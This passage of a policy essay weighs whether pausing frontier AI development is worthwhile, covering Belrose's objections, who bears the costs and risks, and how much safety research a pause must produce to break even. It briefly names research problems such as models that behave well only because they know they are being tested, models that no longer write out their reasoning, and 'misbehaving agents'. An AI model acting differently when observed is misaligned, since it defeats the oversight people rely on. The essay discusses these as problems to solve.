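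The obvious reply is to include the other countries in the pause. A reader of *AI pause will likely backfire (guest post)*, a copy of the essay on LessWrong, called this the crux of the debate. Others defended a national pause as a stopgap until governments could agree on stronger international rules. Belrose objected in a comment on the essay that calling a pause a stopgap does not guarantee an agreement will follow.

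That objection is sound, but a pause can be designed to limit the harm if it doesn't go as hoped. Bostrom thinks the least risky pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead, because it ends by itself when a rival catches up. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so the United States could stop for three and still be ahead. A pause of several years would need the agreement that Belrose considers unlikely. Belrose would oppose such a pause even with an agreement, fearing that a global body strong enough to enforce it would become a permanent tyranny. That danger is greatest if the halt lasts so long that inspectors have to monitor home computers.

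Belrose also expected safety research to suffer because researchers would be stuck with GPT-4, which Belrose considered so well aligned that it was hard to imagine much improvement. As evidence, Belrose cited the years before GPT-3, when the field had no capable models to study and produced mostly theory. This objection was reasonable in 2023 but is much weaker now, because the misbehaving agents of 2026 would give researchers more than enough to study for a year or two.

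### Who would pay, and who is at risk

Bostrom concludes that old, sick or poor people should generally want superintelligence sooner than young and comfortable people should, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Jones similarly finds that poor people have more reason to gamble on growth. Olle Häggström, who was 58, disagreed with Bostrom in *Full speed ahead*. He called Bostrom's position abhorrent in the present circumstances and feared that AI would kill him before he turned 65.

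The argument about poor people also assumes that the benefits reach them. A new drug may take years to get from a rich country to a village clinic, and its owner may charge more than the patients can pay. Extinction would reach the village at the same time as everywhere else. The villagers would face the full risk of going ahead, but they have no vote on it and might get little of the reward.

The financial costs of a pause would fall mainly on chipmakers, indebted data-center companies and people whose savings depend on those companies. Governments could compensate these groups, as Germany compensated the owners of its nuclear reactors, but not a patient who died waiting for a cure. Developers also have reasons to go ahead that the public doesn't share. Binder found that people who care only about their own survival should accept bigger gambles than humanity as a whole should, so executives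 may honestly believe a launch is worth the risk even if it is a bad gamble for everyone else.

### How much safety work would be enough

If a pause produces no safety work and no better rules, it achieves nothing, and on the original assumption 6 million people die whom AI would have saved. To break even, a year's work has to remove about one seventieth of the extinction risk if that risk is 5%, or about one fourteenth if it is 1%. If AI would prevent all 62 million deaths a year, those fractions rise to about one seventh and three quarters respectively, and a pause becomes much harder to justify at the lower risk.

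Extra research time would help only if it produced work that would otherwise have come too late. Researchers would have to use it on problems that now limit how far they can trust AI, such as finding another way to monitor models that no longer write out their reasoning, or telling an honest model from one that behaves well because it knows it is being tested. Finke mentions a more ambitious goal, which is to extract from a model's weights the algorithms it has learned and prove that they meet safety requirements. A team could make useful progress on monitoring within a year, but would probably need much longer for proofs about a frontier model.

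The pause also has to delay the dangerous AI, and Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining barely did so. A delay of a few days would cause few deaths but give safety researchers almost no extra time. A broader pause would give them more time, along with many of the chips and engineers previously devoted to the next model, if companies or governments assigned them to safety work.
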